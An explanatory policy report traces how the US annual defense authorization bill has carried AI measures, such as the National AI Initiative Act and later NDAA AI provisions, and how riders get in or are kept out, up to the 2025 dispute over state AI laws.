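# The US annual defense bill as a vehicle for AI policy: the precedents before the 2025 fight over state AI laws

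## How measures unrelated to defense get into the annual defense bill

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the law in which the US Congress sets defense policy each year and recommends how much to spend on it. It covers the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons programs and some smaller defense activities. Congress also uses it to pass measures on other subjects. A provision attached to a bill on a different subject so that it passes with that bill is called a rider. The National AI Initiative Act became law inside the fiscal 2021 NDAA, and in late 2025 House leaders tried to add a block on state AI laws to the fiscal 2026 NDAA.

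Congress has enacted an NDAA for every fiscal year since 1962. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) counted the FY2021 act as the 60th in a row, and its *Defense Primer* (2025) counted the FY2025 act as the 64th. President Trump signed the FY2026 act on 18 December 2025. The FY2021 act ran to 1,482 pages and the FY2025 act to 794. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, put the FY2026 text released by negotiators at more than 3,000 pages, but that text was in a draft layout, so its page count is not comparable with the other two.

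### A bill that funds nothing

An authorization sets up or continues a program and may name a sum for it. Only an appropriation, which different committees write and Congress passes separately, lets an agency draw money from the Treasury. *Defense Lawmaking* (2020), Amanda Chuzi's study in the Columbia Law Review, gives an example. In 2017 Congress authorized $10 million for a Defense Department cybersecurity scholarship program. The appropriators then provided $5 million.

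The two steps go back to the nineteenth century, partly as a response to riders. Members kept attaching contested measures to spending bills that had to pass, so both chambers adopted rules requiring a separate authorization first. A later statute forbids any appropriation for the armed forces that Congress has not specifically authorized. Chuzi finds that these requirements have no practical force, since one Congress cannot bind the next and a newer appropriation overrides an older statute. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that Congress appropriated $332 billion for fiscal 2020 for agencies and programs whose authorizations had expired. Congress could legally fund the Pentagon the same way.

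Yet Washington treats the NDAA as a must-pass bill, one that Congress is expected to enact whatever else it fails to do. Part of the reason is practical. Many of the authorities in the act expire at the end of the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process, and the FY2026 act carried a 3.8 percent military pay raise. Members also describe the bill as their way of meeting a constitutional duty to provide for the common defense. The deadline is soft, however, because a late NDAA does not close the government as a lapse in appropriations can. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026), Congress has since fiscal 1977 finished the bill an average of 45 days into the new fiscal year, and it took 78 days for FY2026. "Must-pass" therefore describes a habit that members are unwilling to break. Chuzi studies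 how Congress manages to keep putting this bill first and says she does not try to explain why it does.

### Why this bill survived and others lapsed

Other authorization bills once ran on regular schedules too. As of 2020, Congress had not enacted a stand-alone foreign aid authorization since 1985 or authorized State Department spending since 2002. Chuzi blames a crowded calendar and partisan conflict. A 1974 budget law added a yearly budget resolution that takes up much of Congress's time. In the 1990s, House Republican leaders began moving contested policy into appropriations bills, where the threat of a shutdown helped it pass. Later fights over nominations took up Senate floor time that an authorization bill would have needed.

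The two armed services committees escaped this partly because they do little besides the annual defense bill. Between 2009 and 2018 the Senate committee acted on 19 of the 573 bills introduced in its field, and apart from NDAAs it voted on three. Its staff, who often stay for years, generally leave out policy provisions that their counterparts in the other party reject. In the House committee, both the Republican and the Democratic leader of a subcommittee must approve an amendment at that level. Contentious amendments are left until the end, and the negotiators on the final text tend to drop provisions that one chamber passed and the other would find hard to accept. Chuzi relies in part on interviews with people who had worked on the bill, and she had worked in the Senate herself, so this is to some degree the insiders' view of their own process.

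It also predates a period of more contested votes. The House committee approved its FY2027 bill by 44 to 12 in June 2026, with nearly half of its Democrats in favor; Mitchell and Timotija (2026), in *House panel advances $1.15 trillion defense bill after marathon debate*, note that normally only one or two members vote no. The full House then passed the bill by 216 to 212, largely on party lines (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate's version had not advanced beyond committee by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two chambers' texts in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. The previous year's bill also started with a close House vote, 231 to 196, but the final text passed the House by 312 to 112. Agreement between the parties now seems to come late, when the two chambers negotiate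 the final text.

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) passes every year, so it attracts measures on subjects whose own bills do not pass. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* describes it as an occasional vehicle for other committees' legislation "that might not otherwise be considered." Chuzi's main example is foreign policy. A former official of both the State and Defense departments told her that foreign assistance measures "end up all just going through NDAA." The State Department often accepted text that gave its own work to the Pentagon, because a provision dropped from the NDAA was unlikely to pass elsewhere. Using the defense bill also changed the policy, because armed services staff drafted instructions to the Secretary of Defense, and over time the Defense Department's role in aid to foreign militaries grew. Authorizations for civilian technology had also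 lapsed. Of the expired authorizations that the Congressional Budget Office counted for fiscal 2020, 145 belonged to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

### Where outside text can enter

Drafting begins early in the year, around the time of the president's budget request. The Defense Department sends the committees hundreds of legislative proposals, members request provisions, and subcommittee and committee chairs put together a base text. This is the best time to get a provision in, because anything in the chair's draft already has the chair's support. Each committee then debates and votes on amendments at a meeting called a markup. At the House markup in June 2026, members offered about 900 amendments and spent 14 hours debating some of them.

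The chair and the senior minority member can keep a measure out of the draft, and a committee majority can vote it down. In the House, a member whose amendment falls under another committee's jurisdiction typically also needs a letter from that committee's chair waiving the right to have the bill referred there. Without the letter, the whole bill might have to wait while the second committee considers it. The Senate committee does most of this work in closed session, and approved its FY2026 bill that way in July 2025, by 26 to 1. Members of Congress who do not sit on the two committees have no vote at this stage.

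Measures unrelated to defense can be added as amendments on the House floor. Any representative can submit an amendment, but the House Rules Committee, which works closely with the majority leadership, decides which ones the House will consider. It has sometimes allowed hundreds. For the FY2026 bill, the committee also waived all procedural objections to taking the bill up. The chair of the Armed Services Committee then gathers uncontroversial amendments into packages and offers each package "en bloc", for a single vote, so a rider can pass the House without a vote of its own. Members who dislike one item can vote against the package, but that means voting against everything else in it. By 10 September 2025, the House had dealt with package number 4 from chairman Mike Rogers, an Alabama Republican (Congressional Record, 2025).

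The Senate has no equivalent gatekeeper and relies on unanimous consent. Leaders assemble a package of amendments that no senator opposes, and the Senate approves them together. One objection can keep an amendment out, so the sponsor of a rider has to satisfy every colleague who cares about it. In October 2025 the Senate agreed by unanimous consent to a substitute text from its Armed Services chairman, Roger Wicker, that combined the committee's bill with additional provisions. It then passed the bill by 77 to 20. When consent fails, supporters can force a vote only by invoking cloture, a motion to limit debate that takes three-fifths of the Senate, typically 60 votes. This threshold applies to contested amendments and to the bill itself, and the majority party rarely has that many seats, so the minority has a say over what the bill can include without risking its passage.

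The last way to add an unrelated measure is through the negotiation over the final text. Traditionally, a conference committee of members from both chambers settled the differences between the House and Senate bills. For FY2022, FY2023, FY2025 and FY2026, Congress did not set one up, and the leaders of the armed services committees negotiated the text informally. The chairs and senior minority members of the two committees, known as the "Big Four", first met on the FY2026 bill on 18 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Republican Says Compromise Defense Policy Bill Out Next Week* (2025). They released the text on 8 December as an amendment to an unrelated Senate bill, and the House passed it two days later.

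At this stage, text that neither chamber has passed can enter the bill, and party leaders and the White House press for their priorities. Many people can also remove provisions. Roll Call's *House votes overwhelmingly to pass compromise NDAA* (2025) reports that Speaker Mike Johnson removed a provision on fertility care for military families after the House, the Senate and the armed services negotiators had all approved it. Leadership removed two more provisions, one on Confederate names for bases and one on collective bargaining for civilian staff, because of a reported veto threat.

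By then ordinary members have little left to decide. Neither chamber can amend a conference report, and in 2025 the House took up the informally negotiated text under a special rule and the Senate accepted it without changes. The Senate may again need 60 votes to reach a final vote. In the House, the remaining way to apply pressure is to withhold support for the rule for debate. Five Republicans did this in December 2025, some because they wanted unrelated bills added, and the rule passed by 215 to 211 after four of them gave way. Otherwise, a member who objects to one rider must weigh it against the whole bill. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said he had accepted provisions he opposed, and given up others he supported, to move the bill forward.

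### The four-corners convention

Because so many people can stop a provision late in the process, the negotiators want to know in advance that it will not cause trouble. Their test is a four-corners agreement, meaning consent from the chair and the senior minority member of the responsible committee in each chamber. Rogers described this test while House Republican leaders were pressing him to add the block on state AI laws. *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push* (Washington Examiner, 22 November 2025) quotes him as telling Politico that "historically" the NDAA takes in such measures "when the four corners of the committees of jurisdiction agree to it." He understood that they did not agree in this case, and said he would oppose the addition.

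This convention is harder to satisfy than the House waiver letter, which needs only one chair's signature. It also involves the Senate committee and the minority party, whose votes the bill will probably need in the Senate. But it is a custom that no rule of either chamber requires, and Rogers was describing past practice. If House and Senate leaders had the votes, they could add a measure over the objections of any or all of the four corners. Consent also doesn't guarantee a place in the bill, as the fertility provision shows. Each corner has something close to a veto for as long as the Big Four and the party leaders choose to honor the convention.

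A single committee chair can hold up a measure. In the same weeks, Brian Mast, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, held up a repeal of sanctions on Syria through the NDAA by objecting to it. The Washington Examiner reported that Mast removed the obstacle by dropping his objection.

### Two older cases

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites two earlier uses of the bill for wider policy. One is the Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. Its sponsors first proposed it as an amendment to the NDAA, but a separate law created it in 1991. Later NDAAs expanded it, so the case is better evidence that the annual bill can expand a program than that it can start one.

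The other is the FY2019 NDAA, which in effect barred federal agencies, including civilian ones, from using equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecommunications companies. Both measures had a national security purpose that the armed services committees could defend as part of their work. Both also worked through what the federal government funds or buys, and neither overrode state law.

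## 2018 to 2021: the AI commission and the National AI Initiative Act

### The FY2019 act

The FY2019 NDAA, the law that restricted Huawei and ZTE equipment, also carried several provisions on AI. One created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary 15-member body that advised Congress and the president. The Secretary of Defense chose two members and the Secretary of Commerce one. The chairs and senior minority members of six congressional committees, including the two commerce committees, chose the other 12. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission.

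The commission had no authority over agencies or companies, so its recommendations took effect only if someone acted on them. Congress did so mainly through later NDAAs. Elise Stefanik, the New York Republican who had introduced the legislation creating the commission, told the House in December 2020 that the FY2021 bill included 17 of the commission's recommendations, according to the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 6395, William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization* (2020). Most concerned the Defense Department. For example, the bill made the head of the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center report to the deputy secretary instead of the chief information officer, as Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021) explains.

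The FY2019 act also contained an early statutory definition of AI. It lists five kinds of system or technique, and anything that fits one of them counts as AI. The five range from software that learns from data to systems "designed to think or act like a human". Congress wrote the definition for Defense Department work and reused it for civilian agencies in a separate 2020 law.

Two other statutes in the same act regulated private business. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act let a committee of federal agencies review more foreign investments in US companies, including some minority stakes in firms with sensitive technology or data. The Export Control Reform Act gave the Commerce Department permanent authority over exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The previous statute had lapsed in 2001, and presidents had kept the controls in force under emergency powers.

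The export statute is the legal basis for the department's controls on AI chips, though it does not single out those chips. In October 2022 the department began requiring licenses to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and it has revised the rules several times since. The latest change, in November 2026, requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Exporters who break such rules face civil and criminal penalties.

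So an NDAA had included binding rules for technology companies well before 2025. But both statutes dealt with foreign trade and investment, which the federal government already regulated and for which states had no comparable rules to displace.

### How the AI initiative got into the FY2021 act

The National AI Initiative Act began as separate bills in the two chambers. In May 2019 Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced S. 1558, the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. The cosponsors included Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican who had founded the Senate AI Caucus with Heinrich that March. Heinrich also drafted an amendment, the *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act*, to attach the proposal to the FY2020 NDAA, but the proposal did not become law that year.

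The House bill, H.R. 6216, followed on 12 March 2020. Its sponsors were Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, and Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the committee's senior Republican. Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat who sat on both the Science and Armed Services committees, then offered a version of H.R. 6216 as an amendment when Armed Services marked up the defense bill.

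The House Armed Services Committee (2020) listed her amendment for the 1 July markup in a package with several dozen others. Its entry reads, in full, "Establishes a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative." Other amendments in the package called for briefings on underwater ammunition and botulinum vaccines, and two contained recommendations from the AI commission. By 20 July the initiative had become Division E of the bill. The text in the Congressional Record (2020) lists five divisions but still gives the total as four.

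The House passed the bill the next day by 295 to 125, and the Senate passed its own version two days later by 86 to 14. The Senate version had no equivalent of Division E. The Computing Research Association, which represents university computer science departments and other research groups, had worked for the measure and was unsure that it would survive the negotiations. It did, with modest changes, which CRA's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Inches Closer to Passage* (2020) describes:

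- Negotiators widened the list of agencies involved. The whole Defense Department replaced its research agency, DARPA, and the whole Commerce Department replaced its standards institute.
- They softened a requirement that researchers include an ethics statement in grant proposals. The final text only asks agencies to report on options for one.
- They added an AI center at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the weather and ocean agency.
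- They kept the five-year sums for the three main agencies.

CRA also reported that negotiators had removed language on creating "voluntary standards". It guessed that the Senate Commerce Committee might want to write its own bill on the subject. The change was narrower than CRA's account suggests, because the enacted text still allows the standards institute to support such standards.

The responsible committees clearly agreed on the House side, where the chair and the senior minority member of the Science Committee wrote the bill together. The evidence for the Senate is less direct. When the House approved the final text, Johnson and Lucas thanked "our colleagues on the Senate Commerce Committee" for contributing, in a statement published by the House Science Committee (2020). An aide said in Nextgov's *New Session Sparks New Priorities for Senate AI Caucus* (2021) that the caucus had worked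 with House Science for many months. *Landmark artificial intelligence legislation should become law* (2020), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, makes the broadest claim, describing "bipartisan sign-off from nearly 20 committees". None of this is signed consent from the chair and senior Democrat of Senate Commerce, but there is no sign that either objected, and the Act fits the four-corners convention well.

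It also became law without a floor vote of its own in either chamber. The Senate aide called the use of big year-end bills partly a "symptom of gridlock" and said the NDAA "is kind of the place" for such measures. The aide added that many of the AI bills had a national security component, which gave supporters a defense-related reason to use the NDAA as well.

### What the Act set up

Most of Division E is now in the United States Code as *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020). It directs the president to run a ten-year initiative that supports AI research, trains workers and coordinates the work of civilian, military and intelligence agencies. Much of this already existed in some form. President Trump had announced an American AI Initiative by executive order in February 2019, and the Act wrote the idea into law.

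The Act created a National AI Initiative Office within the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The office serves as a point of contact and supports two committees. The interagency committee had two years to write a strategic plan for AI and must update it at least every three years. The Secretary of Commerce appoints outside experts to the advisory committee, which advises the president on matters including US competitiveness and the workforce. The advisory committee also has a subcommittee on police use of AI, including facial recognition.

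A third body, a 12-member task force, had to plan a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers who lack access to either. The idea came partly from the AI commission and had supporters that included Stanford University and Google.

The Act directed the National Science Foundation (NSF) to support a network of AI research institutes. Each is a partnership of universities and other organizations that works on one field, such as agriculture, or on a general problem, such as trustworthiness. Awards last five years, and agencies can renew them. NSF was already funding seven institutes at about $20 million each, according to HealthExec's *Mega dollars, major support forthcoming for AI R&D*, so Congress was again endorsing work that had already begun.

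Congress assigned the standards work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and gave it two years to work with companies and other agencies on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". The framework had to define terms such as explainability, safety and fairness, and offer methods for assessing systems and reducing their risks. It could not require anyone to use particular products. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the act's text in its entry *National AI Initiative Act* (2021).

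Congress also wrote a new definition of AI, shorter than the one from 2018, and US law has kept both. The new one defines AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives that people have set, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The wording closely follows a definition that the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. President Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI used the new definition, and the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* gives it as an example of how Congress has defined the term.

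The Act authorized about $6.35 billion in total:

| Agency | Fiscal 2021 | Fiscal 2025 | Total, 2021 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | $868 million | $1,055 million | $4.80 billion |
| Department of Energy | $200 million | $262 million | $1.15 billion |
| NIST | $64 million | $94 million | $391 million |
| NOAA | $10 million | none | $10 million |

These are authorizations, not appropriations, although Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, wrote that Congress had "appropriated $400 million to NIST".

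### No duties for developers and no preemption

Division E does not restrict what private companies may build or sell, or require them to disclose anything. It describes the risk framework as "voluntary", along with the data sharing it encourages between industry and government. It mentions regulation as a topic on which the advisory committee may give advice. AGORA classifies the law as applying primarily to government.

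The act also contains no preemption clause. It includes state governments as partners: they can join research institutes, their research agencies can apply for Energy Department grants, and NIST must ask for their views. State regulation has since drawn on NIST's AI risk management framework. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI gave companies a possible legal defense if they followed the framework.

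The National AI Initiative Act is strong evidence that Congress will pass civilian AI policy in a defense bill when the policy sets up federal programs and the relevant committees want it. The Act is less useful as a precedent for the 2025 dispute. Division E did not require any company to change its conduct or override any state law, so it did not test whether a measure that did either could pass the same way.

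### What came of it

The Trump administration announced the White House office in January 2021, days before its term ended. The Biden administration appointed the first advisory committee members in 2022. NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and the administration published an updated strategic plan for AI research that May. By then, NSF's network had grown from seven institutes to 25. In July 2025, NSF announced another $100 million for the program, some of it to renew institutes from the first group.

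The research resource has taken longer to establish. The task force delivered its plan in January 2023 and proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. NSF opened a pilot a year later, using existing funds and donated computing time. A permanent resource needed further legislation, and Tech Policy Press reported that the House Science Committee had approved a bill to establish one, the CREATE AI Act. In the same session, the committee approved another bill that would have amended the 2020 Act to add a center for AI safety and reliability research.

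The initiative's legal basis runs until 1 January 2031. The Act dissolved the task force 90 days after its final report. It authorized specific sums only through fiscal 2025, but appropriators can still fund the institutes and the NIST work.

### A rider that did bind private companies

The FY2021 NDAA also contained a very different rider, the Corporate Transparency Act. To stop criminals from hiding money behind shell companies, it required corporations, limited liability companies and similar entities to report their beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control them) to the Treasury Department. The Senate Republican Policy Committee's *H.R.6395* (2020) explains that the reports would go into a nonpublic database that law enforcement and national security agencies could consult. Willful violators faced fines and up to two years in prison.

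The law reached millions of small businesses with no connection to defense contracts, which makes it a counterexample to the claim that the NDAA carries only federal programs. Its sponsors could cite terrorism financing as a security reason, but it would have fitted just as well in a banking bill.

The Act is a weaker precedent for preemption because it added a federal report without displacing the state laws under which companies are formed. States could still require their own reports, and New York later did. In March 2025, after several lawsuits, the Treasury narrowed the federal requirement by exempting companies formed in the United States, so that only foreign companies registered to do business in the country still had to report.

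### The Section 230 demand

While negotiators were finishing the FY2021 bill, President Trump wanted to add a provision on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Section 230 protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post and lets them moderate content in good faith. Trump believed that the platforms used this protection to censor conservatives.

Trump had already threatened to veto the defense bill over a provision to rename military bases that honored Confederate generals. His chief of staff, Mark Meadows, first suggested lifting that threat in return for repealing Section 230, the legal shield for tech companies, Kern and Tiron report in *Trump Threatens to Veto Defense Bill Without Tech Shield Changes*. When that failed, the administration proposed narrowing the shield, with text that resembled a bill by Roger Wicker, then chair of the Senate Commerce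 Committee. Wicker's bill had no Democratic cosponsors. The leaders of the armed services committees and of other committees rejected the idea, and House and Senate leaders took up the discussion. On 1 December 2020, Trump threatened to veto the defense bill unless it "completely terminated" Section 230.

Armed services leaders of both parties answered that repealing Section 230 did not belong in the bill. James Inhofe, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the Senate committee, said that "230 has nothing to do with the military", although he also wanted to repeal it. Adam Smith, then chairman of the House committee, wrote that Trump's threat had "nothing to do with defense". The Hill's *GOP chairman says repeal of tech shield not in defense bill* quotes both men and notes that neither chamber's bill had contained a repeal. Joe Courtney, a Democrat who chaired a House Armed Services subcommittee,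 argued in his office's *Rep. Courtney Statement on the National Defense Authorization Act* (2020) that negotiators could work only with language that one chamber had passed, and that the debate belonged in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican who helped negotiate the final text, told the House that he shared Trump's concerns. But he said the issue "falls outside the jurisdiction of this bill" and deserved a separate vote.

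These objections are hard to take at face value, because the same bill contained a weather agency's AI center and a reporting duty for small companies, neither of which had much more to do with the military than Section 230 did. Inhofe gave a more practical reason in a statement that the Senate Republican Policy Committee published on 8 December. He said members of both parties opposed full repeal, and "because of that, it is impossible" to add it. If he insisted, he said, there might be no NDAA at all. On this account, relevance to defense mattered less than whether a measure threatened the bill's passage, as the repeal did and the AI initiative did not.

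Trump tried to answer the objection that Section 230 was irrelevant to a defense bill. In his veto message of 23 December, the White House's *Presidential Veto Message to the House of Representatives for H.R. 6395* (2020), he called it a national security risk because it "facilitates the spread of foreign disinformation online". Few members changed their minds. The House, which had approved the final bill by 335 to 78, overrode the veto on 28 December by 322 to 87. The Senate, which had approved it by 84 to 13, followed on New Year's Day by 81 to 13, as Nextgov's *Senate overrides Trump's veto; NDAA becomes law* (2021) reports. The override, Congress's first of a Trump veto, enacted the bill with the National AI Initiative Act and without the Section 230 repeal.

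## 2021 to 2025: the AI provisions that followed, and those left out

Every NDAA from FY2022 to FY2026 contained AI provisions. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, writes that since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, most successful federal lawmaking on AI "has occurred within the annual defense bill". Most of these provisions require the Defense Department to take steps such as writing a plan, running a pilot program or reporting to Congress. A few bind civilian agencies, and one restricts private investment.

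| NDAA | Main AI provisions | Whom they bind |
|---|---|---|
| FY2022 | Review of possible military uses of AI, with performance measures | Defense Department |
| FY2023 | Advancing American AI Act | Civilian agencies |
| FY2023 | Five-year plan for AI in military cyber operations | Defense Department |
| FY2024 | Briefings on changes to the autonomous weapons policy | Defense Department |
| FY2025 | Yearly reports on autonomous weapons; legal basis for the AI Security Center | Defense Department, including the National Security Agency |
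| FY2026 | AI Futures Steering Committee; model assessments; DeepSeek bans | Defense Department and intelligence agencies |
| FY2026 | COINS Act on investment in foreign technology | US investors and companies |

### The military and intelligence agencies

Congress has regulated autonomous weapons mostly by asking for information. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before operational use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need. The department can also rewrite the directive, because it is department policy.

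Basumallik and colleagues trace the reporting duties that three NDAAs in a row added. Since the FY2024 act, the Defense Department has had to brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing its directive on autonomous weapons and explain why. The FY2025 act added annual reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys. Section 1061 of the FY2026 act requires written notice of each waiver within 30 days, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Toh (2025) points out in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* that the section does not limit the waivers themselves. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, so the FY2024 briefing duty applies to any changes it makes.

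The FY2025 act also gave a statutory basis to the AI Security Center, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had set up in 2023. A year later Congress directed the center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign governments. Most of the FY2025 act's other AI provisions were small. Akin's *Lawmakers Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* (2024) lists 14 of them, all concerning the Defense Department. They include online AI courses for staff and a trial of AI software in shipyards. A more important one affirms the policy of keeping a human "in the loop" for critical actions in a decision to use nuclear weapons.

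The FY2026 act went further, with nearly two dozen AI provisions. Section 1535 created the AI Futures Steering Committee, a group of senior defense officials who must prepare the department for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI). The final text does not define AGI, but an earlier version described it as AI that could match or exceed human intelligence at most cognitive tasks. The committee has to forecast where the technology is going, assess what adversaries are doing with it and propose a policy for adopting and controlling it. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and dissolves at the end of that year.

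The department had until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that it had done so, though the law does not require an announcement. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. In March Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked the department for a briefing on its plans.

Section 1533 covers AI that the department already uses. A cross-department team must write a standard method for assessing models' performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. The method is due in June 2027, and the department must use it on its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as "major" if it has at least 500 users a year and is not still in research or testing, so a very capable model with a few dozen users could go unassessed. Congress also set no minimum level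 of performance. Kraus doubts that the result will be as cautious as the statute suggests, because the department's January 2026 AI strategy states that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Section 1532 bans the Defense Department from using any AI model made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek or by companies linked to its funder. Section 6604 in effect bans the DeepSeek application from the intelligence agencies' national security systems. Unlike the FY2019 restriction on Huawei, these bans do not cover civilian agencies. Private companies and citizens may still use DeepSeek.

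Sections 6602 and 6603 require the intelligence agencies to track how well AI systems perform and to have testing standards for common uses. Toh calls this framework "threadbare" compared with guidance the Biden White House issued in 2024, but welcomes it as a sign that Congress, not only the president, sets the rules for national security AI.

Section 1513 is the part of the FY2026 act that most directly affects AI companies. It requires the Defense Department to write security standards against risks such as tampering and poisoned training data, and to apply them to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI. The department must weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI down. A company that does not want to meet the standards can decline the contract.

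### Civilian agencies

The Advancing American AI Act, part of the FY2023 NDAA, is the main civilian AI measure of these years and has little to do with defense. It exempts the intelligence agencies entirely and exempts the Defense Department from its best-known requirement, a public inventory of AI uses. The White House budget office, which runs most of the program, briefs the committees on homeland security and government oversight rather than the armed services committees.

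US Congress' *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) sets out four main duties:

- Each agency must keep an inventory of its current and planned uses of AI for five years, and publish it as far as the law allows.
- The budget office must find a way to make AI contracts protect privacy, civil rights and government data.
- The Department of Homeland Security must adopt policies on buying and using AI, including its effects on civil liberties.
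- The budget office must start four pilot projects that use commercial AI to modernize government work across agencies.

The inventories are the most visible result. Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). They classed 445 as "high-impact", and nearly half of those were at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The Act is only partly responsible for the inventories, because executive orders and a budget office memo also require them. The Act's requirement will lapse in early 2028 unless Congress extends it.

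The FY2023 act also contains a purchasing rule that reaches further into the private sector. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2023* (2022) explains that, from December 2027, federal agencies may not buy electronics containing certain restricted semiconductors. Suppliers will have to keep those chips out of products they sell to the government.

### Private investors: how the COINS Act became law

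The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act controls US investment in sensitive technology in China and a few other countries. Congress left similar measures out of two NDAAs before enacting it in a third.

On 25 July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to add an amendment by John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, to its FY2024 bill. The amendment would have required investors to tell the Treasury about stakes in Chinese companies working on semiconductors, AI and other advanced technology. CSIS's *Insight into the Senate's Outbound Investment Mechanism* notes that the sponsors had scaled the proposal back, and it would not have prohibited any investment. Two weeks later President Biden issued an executive order that covered many of the same investments. The Treasury's rules under that order, which took effect in January 2025, required notice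 of some investments and banned others.

The amendment failed in the House. Patrick McHenry, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the Financial Services Committee, and six of his subcommittee chairs wrote to the armed services leaders on 29 November 2023 (House Financial Services Committee, 2023). They argued that China did not depend on American money and that Americans on the boards of Chinese companies gave the United States influence and information. They preferred a bill from their own committee that would impose sanctions on particular Chinese companies, and noted that the amendment fell under their committee's jurisdiction.

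Other senior House Republicans disagreed, including Michael McCaul, who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee. Speaker Mike Johnson dropped the measure and told the chairmen to settle their differences early in 2024, according to Bloomberg's *House Speaker Johnson Drops China Investment Curbs From Defense Bill* (2023). Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican who had signed McHenry's letter, expected the final bill to leave out all financial services provisions, including cryptocurrency bills that McHenry wanted. The outcome resembles the four-corners convention because the objection of one responsible House chair, once the Speaker accepted it, prevailed over 91 votes in the Senate.

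A year later, Johnson and Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, both backed investment controls for the FY2025 NDAA, but this time Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, kept them out. Semafor's *Restrictions on US investment in China may find spot in upcoming funding* (2024) reports that he did so because he opposed the defense bill's limits on transgender health care. He was thus objecting to another part of the bill, not to the controls, which had support in both parties.

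Leaders then put the controls in a stopgap spending bill. Elon Musk and other Republicans brought down that bill in favor of a narrower one, according to NOTUS's *Republican China Hawks Say the Next Government Funding Bill Won’t Have China*. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, suggested in a letter to congressional leaders that Musk had acted to protect investments in China. But the whole bill failed, so the loss of the controls is weak evidence of that motive.

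In 2025 the Senate again put investment controls in its defense bill, and the House again did not. Barr, who this time sponsored the matching House bill, still described its place in the NDAA as "in flux" in early December, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Congress Could Hand Beijing A Win As China Investment Crackdown Falters*. The negotiators included a version of the controls. Senator John Cornyn's *Cornyn, Cortez Masto, Colleagues’ Outbound Investment Measures Signed into Law* (2025) reproduces a statement in which the chair and the senior Democrat of the Senate Banking Committee welcomed it. McHenry's committee had asked for sanctions in 2023, and the final text also lets the Treasury impose them on Chinese entities that deal with China's military or intelligence services.

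The COINS Act lets the Treasury prohibit or require notice of US investments in AI, advanced chips, quantum technology, supercomputing and hypersonic systems. It covers China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. Kraus reports that it authorizes $150 million a year for two years. The Treasury asked appropriators for less than $10 million, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026).

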